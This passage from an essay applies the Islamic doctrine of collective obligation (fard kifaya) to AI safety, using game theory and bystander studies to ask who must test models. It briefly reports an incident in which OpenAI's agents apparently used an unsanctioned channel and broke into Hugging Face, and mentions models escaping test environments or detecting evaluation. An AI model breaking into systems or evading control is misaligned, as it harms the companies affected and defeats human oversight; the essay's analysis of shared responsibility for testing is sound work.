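Suppose the town needs 500 defenders and only 300 of its people can fight. All 300 must fight, because none of them can claim that the others are enough. The nearest village has 120 people who can fight, and they must all go too, which leaves the defence 80 short. The next town along the road has 400 people who can fight, so the duty there is still collective. Eighty of them must go, and once they are on their way, the other 320 may stay home. People in a distant city have no duty to act yet. But if the 80 never set out, all 400 are at fault and the duty passes to people further along the road.

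IslamOnline's wording covers people who neglect the duty as well as people who try and fail. If 100 of the town's 300 hide in their cellars, the neighbours have to make up the difference even though they did not cause the shortage. Presumably the 100 remain at fault, since otherwise people could escape a duty by neglecting it for long enough.

The example shows that a task can be an individual obligation in one place and a collective one a few miles away, on the same day and for the same purpose. It also shows that distance excuses people only while those closer can cope.

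IslamOnline considers all of these routes too dependent on circumstances to serve as a general system for sharing out duties. It prefers a rule, drawn from al-Shatibi, that a person's gifts, abilities and inclinations can make a collective obligation their personal duty. The article argues that because God is just and people's gifts are unequal, what God asks of people must take account of their gifts.

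This probably reads too much into al-Shatibi's text. He tells communities to train people for the work that suits them, but he does not tell every gifted person that the work is already their individual duty. The article's formula applies only where a collective obligation has not yet been sufficiently met, so it also depends on circumstances. It is mainly useful for suggesting whom to look for first when there is a shortage.

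### A laboratory with an unreleased model

None of these authors applies the routes to AI, so the following is an inference. A company that has trained an AI model but not released it is in much the same position as the village doctor. Until outsiders can run the model, only the developer can test whether it is dangerous, so the duty to test it is the developer's own. Excellent evaluators elsewhere do not change this, just as a hospital in the capital does not relieve the village doctor of his duty if its doctors cannot reach the village.

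The comparison is imperfect because the village doctor did not cause the shortage of doctors, whereas a developer chooses to keep its model private and can let evaluators in whenever it likes. Lacking the staff to test for a particular danger is therefore a poor excuse. On al-Shatibi's reasoning, those who cannot do a task must put forward those who can, so a developer without the necessary expertise would have to give access to people who have it. A company is also not an accountable person in the jurists' sense, so the duty would have to fall on individuals, starting with those who control access to the model and those who can order or stop a test.

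A developer can also take on a duty by starting a test. One that sets AI agents to work on a hacking exercise is more like the soldier than the student, because the agents can do harm if their supervisors lose interest halfway through. The developer may end the exercise early, but it must first shut the agents down properly.

If the developer fails to test the model, or tests it badly, the duty should pass to whoever is next nearest. Nearness to a besieged town is measured by distance, but nearness to a model would depend on having access or the power to obtain it, so a regulator that can demand tests would come well ahead of an ordinary user. A full division of the work would also have to consider what public authorities may assign to whom.

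Once the developer releases the model, outside researchers can run many of the tests themselves, and those tests become a collective obligation. Tests that depend on the training data or on unreleased versions of the model remain the developer's duty for as long as nobody else has access to that material.

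## What happens when everyone assumes that someone else has acted?

If any of fifty research groups could run a particular test on a public model, each may assume that another has already done so. If all fifty assume this, nobody runs the test. Jurists faced the same problem with funerals, where they thought one person's act could free another from the duty. They had to decide how sure a person must be that others had acted before staying at home, and most required less than certainty.

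### Why the duty ends

When four people bury a man, the whole town is freed from the duty to bury him. The comparison with a debt that somebody else pays does not quite explain this, because one person's bodily act does not normally count as another's. My fasting, for example, does not fulfil your duty to fast. Al-Qarafi answered that the four and the rest of the town are freed for different reasons. The four did what the law required. They did not act on behalf of the others, who are freed because the man is in his grave and burying him can do no further good, so the reason for the duty has gone.

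Saeed al-Omari (2026), in *The Relation of Collective Obligations to Reward and Punishment*, records an objection from the philosopher al-Suhrawardi (died 1191). Al-Suhrawardi argued that if everyone had the duty and most people then lost it without doing anything, God must have withdrawn a command, which only a new command can do. Al-Zarkashi replied that a demand can also end because the reason for it no longer exists. This is the same point al-Qarafi made, and it seems to answer the objection.

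If a duty lasts only as long as the reason for it, it can end without anyone performing it. Al-Omari's example is a body that fire or a wild animal has destroyed. Burial is meant to cover the dead, and nothing is left to cover. *What Do We Owe Others*, an essay on Islamic moral theology, describes a modern case in which migrant families arrive hungry in a town. The town council, whose members include Muslims and non-Muslims, takes them into the civic centre and feeds them from municipal funds. According to the essay, the council has not performed a collective obligation, since that requires a religious intention. But the town's Muslims no longer have a duty to feed the families, because the families are no longer hungry. Presumably the duty would return if the money ran out.

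### When belief is enough

People at home usually cannot see the grave. Al-Razi therefore made the duty depend on preponderant belief (*ghalabat al-zann*), a well-founded belief short of certainty, which jurists accept as a basis for action in many parts of the law. He argued that people can only form a belief about whether others will act, because they cannot know for certain.

Al-Qarafi gave the same rule, and al-Isnawi (died 1370) set out its consequences in a passage that Miqdadi quotes. Suppose a traveller has died on the road between two villages, and either village could bury him. Al-Isnawi's cases then look like this:

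| The upper village believes | The lower village believes | Who must go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lower village has buried him | The upper village has buried him | Nobody |
| The lower village has not buried him | The upper village has not buried him | Both villages |
| The lower village has buried him | The upper village has not buried him | The lower village |

In the top row, the body stays on the road and nobody is at fault. Al-Razi accepted this outcome. He wrote that the duty lapses for each group that believes another will act, even if this means nobody acts.

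This considerably weakens the rule's second clause, that everyone sins if the duty goes unperformed. Some jurists worded that clause to allow for honest mistakes. Al-Nawawi said that everyone without an excuse sins, and Ibn Juzayy (died 1340) said that people sin if they agree among themselves to abandon the duty. Al-Omari infers from Ibn Juzayy's wording that people who made no such agreement and believed others were acting have not sinned, even if nobody acted.

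The rule of belief is also hard to reconcile with al-Qarafi's own account of why duties end. If the duty to bury the traveller ends when its reason is gone, the villagers' belief cannot end it, because he still needs burying. It makes more sense to treat the belief as an excuse, so that the duty still stands but the villagers are blameless for as long as they have good grounds to think that someone has met it. When a shepherd reports that the body is still there, both villages must go. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (died 1044), a Mu'tazili theologian, put the rule in roughly this way. Al-Omari reports him as saying that a person who omits the act while believing that someone else is seeing to it does not deserve blame. Al-Razi and al-Isnawi wrote that the duty itself lapses, but the difference matters little in practice, provided that people change their minds when the news arrives.

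### Doubt and the duty to ask

Jurists distinguished preponderant belief from doubt (*shakk*), in which a person finds two possibilities equally likely. Doubt does not excuse anybody. Miqdadi attributes to Ibn Qudama the case of someone who learns of a death and is unsure whether anyone has washed and shrouded the body. The old dispute about whom the command addresses affects whether this person must go and find out. On the majority view, they must, because the duty certainly applied to them and doubt cannot remove a duty that is certain. On the view that only some unspecified members owe the duty, they need not check, because they have no reason to think the command was addressed to them.

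Miqdadi criticises this argument. He argues that collective obligations depend on reasonable belief, so doubt is irrelevant, and a person who suspects that nobody has acted must act and may not use feigned ignorance as an excuse. He also fears that people would use the argument to escape their duties, since anyone could claim not to be one of those addressed.

The second criticism is a good one, but it weakens only the minority view, not the duty to check. The first seems mistaken. Al-Isnawi's cases cover people who believe that the task is done and people who believe that it is not, but they omit people who have no belief either way. Someone in that position has to do something, and the obvious thing to do is to find out.

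A person who is confident that someone else has acted may still have been careless. Al-Ghazali distinguished three groups of people when a collective obligation goes unperformed. People who knew of the need and could have met it are at fault. People who did not know but should have inquired are also at fault. People who could not have known are not. If an old widow has been dead for a week, the next-door neighbor who hasn't seen her in that time is in the second group, and her cousin in another city is probably in the third.

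In the Hugging Face break-in, the scheme would put the OpenAI team that saw the agents' unsanctioned channel in May among those who knew, to the extent that its members had the power to act. Hugging Face's staff could not have known of the channel. The leaders who restarted the tests in July probably belong in the middle group if they did not know of it either, since it was presumably their job to ask.

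People can become obliged to act when they learn that others have not. Sadr al-Shari'a, a fourteenth-century Hanafi jurist quoted by al-Omari, held that people further away must perform the funeral prayer once they hear that the dead person's neighbours have neglected it. If nobody performs it, he held, everyone the news reached has sinned. Al-Omari adds that the fault may be greater for someone nearby than for someone who would have had a hard journey.

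A minority wanted a stricter rule. Al-Omari notes a view, mentioned by Taqi al-Din al-Subki, that people are released only when they know the act has been done. The argument is that people know they have the duty, so only knowledge can end it, and that this does not demand the impossible, because anyone who wants to be certain can do the task in person. Applied to funerals, the rule would require much of a town to turn out for every death. Miqdadi rejects any demand for certainty because of the hardship it would cause. But the strength of that objection, and of al-Razi's point about the limits of knowledge, depends on the case. Both are weak if only three people could have done the task and they can easily telephone each other to check.

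It also matters who supplies the information. *Tamhid al-Qawa'id*, a manual of legal principles by the Shi'i jurist Zayn al-Din al-Amili (died 1558), asks whether the community's duty is met when the only person to pray over a dead man is known to be untrustworthy. Parts of the prayer are known only to the person praying, and the law requires people to verify what an untrustworthy person tells them. But this person's prayer is valid in itself, and the law generally presumes that a Muslim has performed an act correctly. Al-Amili's problem is that the prayer may have been performed correctly while the rest of the town has no sound basis for relying on it.

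Al-Juwayni thought that people should not look for reasons to stay at home. He wrote that those able to perform collective obligations should hurry to do so, because these duties come to be neglected when people leave them to one another.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Al-Juwayni's worry has an exact counterpart in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a group whose members would all benefit from a task that any one of them could do. In Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke's description, several people become aware of the task at the same moment. Everybody gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them does it, and nothing if nobody does. Each person who does it gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*, even if others do it too.

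Each person is better off abstaining if someone else acts and acting if nobody else does, but has to choose without knowing what the others have chosen. The usual approach is to look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. When everyone is in the same position and behaves in the same way, the only equilibrium is one in which each person leaves the choice partly to chance.

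Let *q* be the probability that a given person abstains, and let there be *N* people. Someone who acts is certain to end up with *b* − *c*. Someone who abstains gets *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people abstain too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). The abstainer can therefore expect *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). People will mix the two choices only if they do equally well from both, so

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

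The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, two people will leave the task undone 4 per cent of the time, and ten people about 17 per cent. Adding people makes failure more likely because each new person gives the others another reason to hold back. On average, each person ends up with *b* − *c*, the same as if they had done the task themselves.

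The second clause of the jurists' rule changes the calculation. If everyone suffers a penalty *p* when nobody acts, abstaining is riskier, and the same reasoning gives *q* = (*c*/(*b*+*p*))^(1/(*N*−1)). The last column of the table shows the effect of a penalty equal to the benefit, again with a cost of one fifth.

| People in the group | Chance that a given person abstains, no penalty | Chance that nobody acts, no penalty | Chance that nobody acts, with penalty |
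| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

So a shared penalty helps, but large groups still do worse than small ones. *Cooperation as a Volunteer's Dilemma and the Strategy of Conflict* reaches a similar result using a different model, in which someone is more likely to act when failure would do more damage.

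An individual obligation would instead penalize each person who abstains, whatever the others do. Once the penalty outweighed the burden of acting, all ten people would act and nine of them would have wasted their effort. This seems to support al-Qarafi's explanation for collective obligations, that the law does not want people to act needlessly.

The game also shows a weakness in the rule of belief. In the equilibrium without a penalty, a person who abstains thinks it 80 per cent likely that somebody else will act, however large the group is. Jurists did not put numbers on preponderant belief, but 80 per cent sounds like enough. If it is, all ten people have an excuse, and the penalty affects none of them. If all ten rely on that excuse, nobody acts and their belief turns out to be false. General confidence that somebody in a group this size is bound to act is therefore not a sound basis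 for abstaining. The belief needs evidence about what a particular person has done or undertaken to do.

The same game has better outcomes. If everyone knows that one named person will act, that person does best by acting and the others by abstaining, so the task is always done once. Such an outcome can be reached when a duty falls on one person, as it does on the only doctor in a village.

### A seizure over the intercom

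Diekmann connected his game to an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968 as *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put students at New York University alone in small rooms, supposedly to spare them embarrassment, and had them discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Some students believed that they were alone with him on the line, while others believed that one or four more students were listening. The intercom let only one person speak at a time, so nobody could find out what the others were doing.

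The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent had gone for help by the end of the seizure. With one other supposed listener the figure was 62 per cent, and with four others it was 31 per cent. Everyone in the first group eventually went, but only 62 per cent of the last group did so within the six minutes allowed. The students who stayed were still concerned about the man. Many were trembling when the experimenter came in, and asked whether he was all right.

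Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. As the number of listeners grew, each student became much less likely to go for help, roughly as the theory predicts, but the victim's chance of getting help barely changed. A student who was the only listener had an 85 per cent chance of going for help. With two listeners, the chance for each was 62 per cent, and with five it was 31 per cent. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would go was about 86 per cent with two listeners and 84 per cent with five. Later experiments on the game have also tended to find more volunteering than the equilibrium predicts.

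Evidence from real emergencies is even more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They counted a bystander as intervening if, for example, the person gestured to an aggressor to calm down, pulled someone away or comforted the victim. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the conflicts, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. The rate of intervention did not differ significantly between the three cities, although Cape Town is far more dangerous than Lancaster.

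Both studies may well be right, because they measured different things. Each member of a crowd can be less likely to step in while the crowd as a whole is more likely to include someone who does. The studies also differed in what people could see. On a street, everybody can see that nobody has stopped the fight. The students in New York could hear the emergency but couldn't tell whether help was coming, and several of them probably hoped it was.

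*Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, notes that many large groups overcome the temptation to leave things to others. But organisations that test AI models in private are closer to the students than to a crowd in Amsterdam, because each knows of a danger in general terms but can't see what the others are doing.

### A circle of reliance

In an invented case, a developer is about to release a model, and somebody ought to find out whether it can break out of the isolated environment in which it is supposed to run. The developer hired an outside evaluator, gave it two weeks with the model, and believes that the evaluator ran this test. The evaluator spent the two weeks measuring how well the model could hack, as its contract required. Its staff believe that the regulator will block the release until someone has dealt with the risk of escape. The regulator does not test models.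 Its officials have read the developer's safety report, which mentions two weeks of outside evaluation, and they believe that the developer is handling the risk.

All three beliefs have some basis, and none of the three organisations is lying. On a literal reading of al-Isnawi's rule, all of them are free of the duty, and the model is released untested. The limits on the rule give a more sensible answer, because the organisations are specialists, they are close to the danger, and there are only three of them. Under al-Ghazali's scheme, the responsible people in each organisation should have inquired, and they share the fault because they did not.

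For the beliefs to be well founded, the developer needed a report from the evaluator that listed the tests it had run, the version of the model it had tested, the access it had been given and, most importantly, what it had left out. Omissions are easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI's outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked, but anyone who heard only that outsiders had investigated the break-in might have assumed that they had examined this too.

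The evaluator needed to know which tests the regulator requires before a release, and whether its officials check the results or only file them. A published list or a letter would be enough.

The regulator's belief is the hardest to justify, because the developer wants to release its model and only its own staff have direct knowledge of much of what it reports about its testing. As with al-Amili's funeral prayer, the work may have been excellent, but the regulator has no good reason to rely on it until someone outside the company has checked it. Officials could ask for the raw test records, repeat a sample of the tests, or have someone the developer does not pay do so. If the details would help an attacker, the developer could show them to the regulator in confidence and publish only the fact that the test took place.

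Checking one link at a time might not reveal that the parties are relying on each other in a circle. The regulator could confirm that the evaluator had the model for two weeks and still not know whether anyone had run a particular test. It would be more useful to ask each party who ran that test, and when. The developer would name the evaluator, the evaluator would say that it had left the test to the regulator, and the regulator would point back to the developer, making it clear that nobody had run it. Reliance is well founded only if the chain ends with someone who did the work. A promise to do it may justify waiting, but only until the day of release.

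The easiest thing for an organisation to disclose is what it has not tested. Once an evaluator has written "we did not test for escape", no reader can claim to believe that it did, and under al-Isnawi's rule the duty binds every reader who could act on it. Diekmann's problem remains, since three organisations can all know that a test is missing and each wait for another to pay for it. It would help if whichever organisation took on the test listed its name and a due date beside the gap. If the date passed without a result, the others would know that they could no longer rely on that organisation to do the test.

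## Which AI safety tasks could be collective obligations?

If nobody runs a safety test, people are at fault only if they had a duty to see that someone ran it. Jurists gave reasons for each collective obligation they listed, explaining, for example, why a town needs a cupper and why somebody must bury the dead. But as Zulfiqar points out, they never stated a general criterion for adding new ones. Anyone who wants to add AI safety to the list has to work out what the jurists' reasons have in common and argue from them.

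### Grounds for adding a duty

The most useful explanation of why a task counts as a collective obligation is need, the reason al-Ghazali gave for including trades such as cupping. According to Wahb, he also sorted these obligations by whether their benefits are religious, worldly or both. AI safety would belong with medicine and weaving, whose benefits are mainly worldly.

Public welfare is a second ground for treating a task as a collective obligation. Jurists commonly say that the law aims to preserve religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Wahb concludes that the community must study and apply every science it needs for those aims. If people's lives depend on someone understanding how AI models fail, that expertise counts as one of those sciences.

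Some researchers think that a great many lives depend on AI safety work. Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026), an editorial on a lecture in Toronto, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance of human extinction at about 10 per cent if development continues unchecked. These are personal estimates, but the argument from need works with far lower ones. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average.

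The jurists' lists cover needs that arise in every town, such as those created by illness and death, but they also include preparing an army and guarding the borders, which are duties even in years when nobody invades. AI safety tasks could therefore qualify even though an AI catastrophe may never happen. The jurists knew from experience that invasions happen, and the Hugging Face break-in now provides some experience of developers losing control of AI agents, though on a much smaller scale than extinction.

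A few companies created the need for AI safety work, which is a good reason to give developers the first responsibility for it. One could also argue that they have the only responsibility. A town doesn't choose to have disease, but it could do without advanced AI, so perhaps safety is simply a condition that developers must meet before they build, and the rest of the community owes nothing. But the companies' role is a weaker reason to excuse everybody else, because a bystander must rescue a drowning child even if somebody pushed the child in.

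The more serious worry is that the grounds are too broad. If preventing harm and bringing benefit were enough to create a collective obligation, developing AI to cure diseases would qualify as much as making AI safe, and a company could cite the duty as a reason to go faster. Al-Ghazali narrows the candidates by distinguishing indispensable work from useful refinement, and by defining a collective obligation as one where it does not matter who does the work. Together, these suggest two questions to ask of any AI safety task: would the community suffer serious harm if nobody did it, and could some people do enough of it to release everyone else from the duty? For most safety tasks the answer to the first is clearly yes, but for some the second is much harder to satisfy.

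### What Muslim authors have proposed

The closest link between fard kifaya and AI is Aboussad's (2025) keynote for the Muslim Council of Britain, *Why Muslims Must Lead in AI*. According to a published summary, Aboussad urged imams and scholars to learn the basics of AI and present it as a communal obligation. The summary mentions surveillance of Muslims, predictive policing and the use of AI to choose bombing targets, and its remedies include building ethical alternatives, challenging companies from within and demanding transparency. The obligation therefore seems to be for Muslims to master AI and resist its abuse. The summary does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities or say how much work would be enough to release others from the obligation.

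*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a long paper for the Yaqeen Institute, mentions *fard kifaya* only once, when discussing how to rank competing duties. It calls the work ahead "a collective responsibility", but does not set out the jurists' rule or apply it to a task. Some of its proposals would still suit the category. It proposes that Muslim scholars, technologists and lawyers form a consortium to set standards, audit AI systems and argue for better policy. It also suggests that seminaries and research institutes keep a public list of AI questions in order of priority, which would help people see which ones nobody had taken up.

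Two other sources reach similar conclusions without using the category of collective obligation. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, relies on public interest and on "blocking the means to harm", the principle that the law may prohibit an otherwise permissible act because it leads to harm. He refers to individual and collective responsibility together, but thinks reform must begin with each user's intentions and habits. Canadian Muslim Journal supports compulsory independent safety audits and global limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in every area.

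An Arabic study published by IslamOnline treats AI as permissible in principle but judges particular systems by their form and purpose. Clearing mines is a legitimate purpose, for example, but making deepfakes to blackmail people is not. These criteria cover what a developer may build, but not whether anyone has a duty to check the result.

Medicine is a better precedent. Wahb's proposed duty to fight the coronavirus pandemic would presumably include vaccination, which involves several tasks. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the world, but many clinics must administer it, and a disease can survive in the one country that fails to vaccinate. AI safety also consists of several tasks, some of which may be collective obligations while others are not.

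### How efforts add up

Economists have a way to tell such tasks apart. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island on which each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. He contrasted this with defences against a single incoming missile, where only the best shot matters. Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and the table uses examples of the kind he discusses. In it, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* parties, and *k* is the level at which the purpose is met, which corresponds to the jurists' sufficiency.

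| What decides the result | Level achieved | Example | When the purpose is met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best single effort | max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | One party reaches *k* |
| The sum of efforts | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | The total reaches *k* |
| The weakest contributor | min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Eradicating smallpox | Every party reaches *k* |

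Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1, and the required level, *k*, is 8. If the result depends only on the largest effort, the first country has done enough for all three. If it depends on the sum, the total of 15 is also enough. If it depends on the smallest effort, the result is only 1, and the first country cannot raise it by doing more.

The jurists' first clause, that performance by some releases the rest, exactly fits a task where the best single effort decides the result. It also fits a task where contributions add up, such as defending a wall, once the total is high enough. When the weakest contributor decides the result, everybody has to do their part, so nobody's performance can release anybody else. However, stronger contributors could help weaker ones, and a duty to give that help can be collective. During the campaign against smallpox, for example, rich countries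 had good reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

Finding a way to make AI models reliably pursue what people intend (an alignment method) looks like a best-effort task. If one team found a method that worked on every model and published it, other teams would not need to find it again. A company that kept the method secret would not release other developers from the obligation, because their models would be as dangerous as before.

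Until a team succeeds, though, other researchers aren't excused just because it is trying. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one will succeed is about 65 per cent. A researcher who stays out of the field because somebody else is already working on the problem is like a bystander who goes home when the first swimmer enters the water, before seeing whether the swimmer can reach the victim. Once a method exists, every developer of a dangerous model has to use it, so only the discovery can be a collective obligation.

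The success of model evaluation depends partly on the best single effort and partly on the total of all efforts. For one test on one model, a single competent evaluator may be enough, although a second can catch the first one's mistakes. But there are many models, and each needs many tests. An excellent study of whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not show whether it can escape from its test environment, and a hundred groups testing chatbots for offensive language cannot make up for having no one test for escape. Al-Ghazali made a similar complaint, as Wahb recounts, about towns that had more jurists than they needed but no Muslim physician.

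Responding to incidents is even more mixed. Only one person may need to raise the alarm, so this is a best-effort task for anyone who sees the danger. Stopping the harm often depends on who controls the systems involved. During the Hugging Face break-in, only OpenAI could shut down its agents, Hugging Face had to secure its own systems, and JFrog had to repair its own software. Those were individual obligations because nobody else had the access to carry them out. Replacing exposed credentials is a task for each account holder, and one careless user can leave a way in. Collective obligations cover what any competent group could provide for the others, such as a shared channel for warnings or a team of investigators ready to travel.

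### Not building a dangerous model

Refraining from dangerous development is the hardest task to treat as a collective obligation. If nine companies decide not to build a model that could escape human control and a tenth builds it, everyone is exposed to the danger. Some companies cannot perform this duty for the rest, so the restraint of the nine does not entitle the tenth to go ahead. Barrett treats mutual restraint as a separate problem, in which countries must agree on what they ought not to do. Every duty on Wahb's long list requires action rather than restraint.

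Muslim authors have already proposed prohibitions for AI that work in the same way. AbuTaleb and colleagues would forbid anyone to let an AI model issue religious rulings by itself. Presumably a mosque that broke the ban would not be excused because every other mosque in the city had obeyed it. Everyone able to build a dangerous model therefore seems to have an individual obligation not to build it.

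Restraint may still do some good even if only some companies refrain. Suppose ten companies could each build a risky model, and each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all ten go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If five refrain, it falls to about 10 per cent, so restraint is not always a pure weakest-contributor problem. But each of the other five companies still creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and their rivals' restraint does not make that risk more acceptable.

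A company that has good reason to think its model would endanger the public already has a duty not to build it, without any theory of shared duties. One could also reach this conclusion by treating restraint as a collective obligation whose purpose is that nobody builds such a model. That purpose needs every potential builder's cooperation, just as defending a wall may need all ten of the people able to fight. Under the rules of assignment, the collective obligation then becomes an individual obligation for each builder. This reasoning is sound but indirect.

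Separating restraint from enforcement is more promising. Forbidding wrong is a standard collective obligation, and Wahb notes that it includes preventing others from doing wrong as well as speaking against it. If a regulator stops a dangerous training run, nobody else has to. If nobody stops it, everyone who knew of the run and had the power to prevent it is at fault, along with the company. Preventing dangerous development is therefore a collective obligation, even though refraining from it is an individual one. The nine careful companies have met their individual obligation not to build the model, but they still share the duty to prevent the tenth from building it.

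Enforcement depends on other work that some people can do for everyone. Someone has to determine which abilities make a model too dangerous to build, and how an outsider could detect a secret training run. A company cannot deliberately stay within a limit that nobody has defined. Al-Shatibi's maxim that whatever is indispensable to an obligation is itself obligatory would make defining the limit a duty as well, and every country could use the same good definition.

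Competition makes restraint harder. AbuTaleb and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which in February 2026 retreated from safety limits it had adopted unilaterally. A developer might go further and argue that it has a duty to keep building, because otherwise less careful rivals will lead the field. It would then be claiming that keeping the most powerful models in responsible hands is a collective obligation, which it performs on behalf of the public.

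That claim is not absurd, but Islamic law puts strict conditions on pleas of necessity. The IslamOnline study would normally forbid robots with a full human form. It allows them for work such as clearing mines if the need is pressing, the machine would be useless without that form and there is no alternative, and then only as far as the need requires. A developer that relied on the same principle would have to show that its model reduced the total danger and that nobody could stop its rivals instead. It would also have to stop when the need ended. The developer would be judging its own case with a great deal of money at stake, so others would have reason to doubt its conclusion. AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, which counts against the developer's claim.

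### How much is enough when models keep changing?

Burying one person does not meet a town's duty to bury the next. Similarly, testing one AI model does not meet the duty to test its successor, which may have abilities the earlier model lacked. The duty can return even without a new release. AbuTaleb and colleagues point out that developers can update a system overnight and introduce errors that users know nothing about. For AI tools in religious settings, they want a committee of scholars and technical experts to review every update.

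Jurists dealt with recurring needs by asking whether a community had the capacity to meet them. Wahb reports that Shafi'i jurists discussed this capacity in terms of distance: there should be a mufti within the distance at which a traveller may shorten the daily prayers, and a judge within a distance based on whether a cry for help would bring a response. The fifteenth-century scholar al-Suyuti added that one mufti is not always enough for a locality. These standards depend on whether people can get help in time, so a larger region needs more muftis.

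For AI, a comparable standard would be that competent people can test every dangerous model before its release and respond to every serious incident before the harm spreads. Suppose evaluators can thoroughly examine 20 models a year and developers release 30. Ten models would then reach the public without a proper examination, and the duty would be unmet however hard the evaluators worked. Either training and paying for more evaluators or releasing fewer models would close the gap. Developers therefore partly control how much safety work is needed, and a developer that releases models faster than anyone can test them cannot blame the gap entirely on a lack of evaluators.

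Some of the work carries over from one model to the next because evaluators can reuse well-designed tests, just as an undertaker can use the same skills at each funeral. But old tests become less informative if newer models pass them easily or detect that they are being tested. Sufficiency would therefore require the means to develop new tests as well as a stock of existing ones.

Published estimates give only a rough idea of present capacity. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each, which can miss people whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety.

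Spending is harder to measure because companies rarely publish their safety budgets. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, had £27 million to distribute. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion for 2024. The two funds are only part of safety spending, but even ten times their total would be well under 1 per cent of that investment.

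Staff numbers and funding can't establish whether the work is sufficient, since one good alignment method could achieve more than a thousand mediocre researchers. Assessments of what companies do are more relevant. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published grades for eight companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Outside experts assigned the grades using evidence the institute had collected on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what companies chose to disclose, so small differences between companies mean little, but no company scored above a D for its preparations against catastrophe and loss of control.

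The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they intend to manage the risks of their most advanced models. These frameworks are promises, so a reader would need separate evidence that the companies had kept them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though the company had published such a framework long before.

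Anyone who knows these assessments would struggle to form a preponderant belief that others are doing enough for AI safety as a whole. But a funder or researcher who has seen the results of a specific test on a specific model might reasonably believe that others have done enough on that test.

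## How would the duty be divided among developers, regulators and users?

Even when it is clear that too few people are testing AI models, someone has to determine who should do more. Premodern jurists left many decisions of this kind to the ruler, including the size of an army and the upkeep of foundlings. A legislature or regulator could fill that role for AI safety. But the jurists did not think the duty itself came from the ruler.

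### From the ruler to the legislature

The ruler could turn a shared duty into one person's duty. Ibn Qudama, the Hanbali jurist, listed three situations in which fighting becomes an individual obligation: the armies have met, the enemy has reached a town, or the ruler has called a person up. He based the third on a saying of the Prophet that those summoned to go out must go. Shafi'i jurists also allowed the ruler to compel the only qualified person in a district to serve as judge.

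When a ruler appoints the only qualified judge, he enforces a duty the judge already has, because nobody else can do the job. But when he summons one man to a campaign that any of a thousand could have joined, he turns a shared duty into that man's individual duty. AI legislation can do either. A law that makes a developer test its unreleased model enforces a duty the developer already has, since nobody else can access the model. If fifty research groups could test a public model and an agency appoints one of them, the test becomes that group's individual duty. The other forty-nine then have good reason not to run the test, as long as the agency makes sure that somebody completes it.

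The rule about foundlings suggests that the state should also pay for necessary work that nobody else will fund. The British Prime Minister's Office reports in its statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026) that the latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Moral encouragement alone would probably achieve little. Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, quotes the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's finding that ethics guidelines have almost no effect on how technology professionals behave. The finding is based largely on one study of software developers, but AI companies could also lose a great deal of money by following inconvenient advice. Loriga concludes that AI needs a practical agreement on the common good and someone to enforce it.

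Legislation is still an imperfect substitute for the ruler's summons. A commander could count the defenders on the wall himself, but a parliament depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. Laws also tend to set minimum standards, so a company can comply fully and still leave the public in danger, whereas the jurists held that the duty to defend a town lasted until the town was safe. Companies that break the law face fines, but they do not answer to God as people bound by a collective obligation do.

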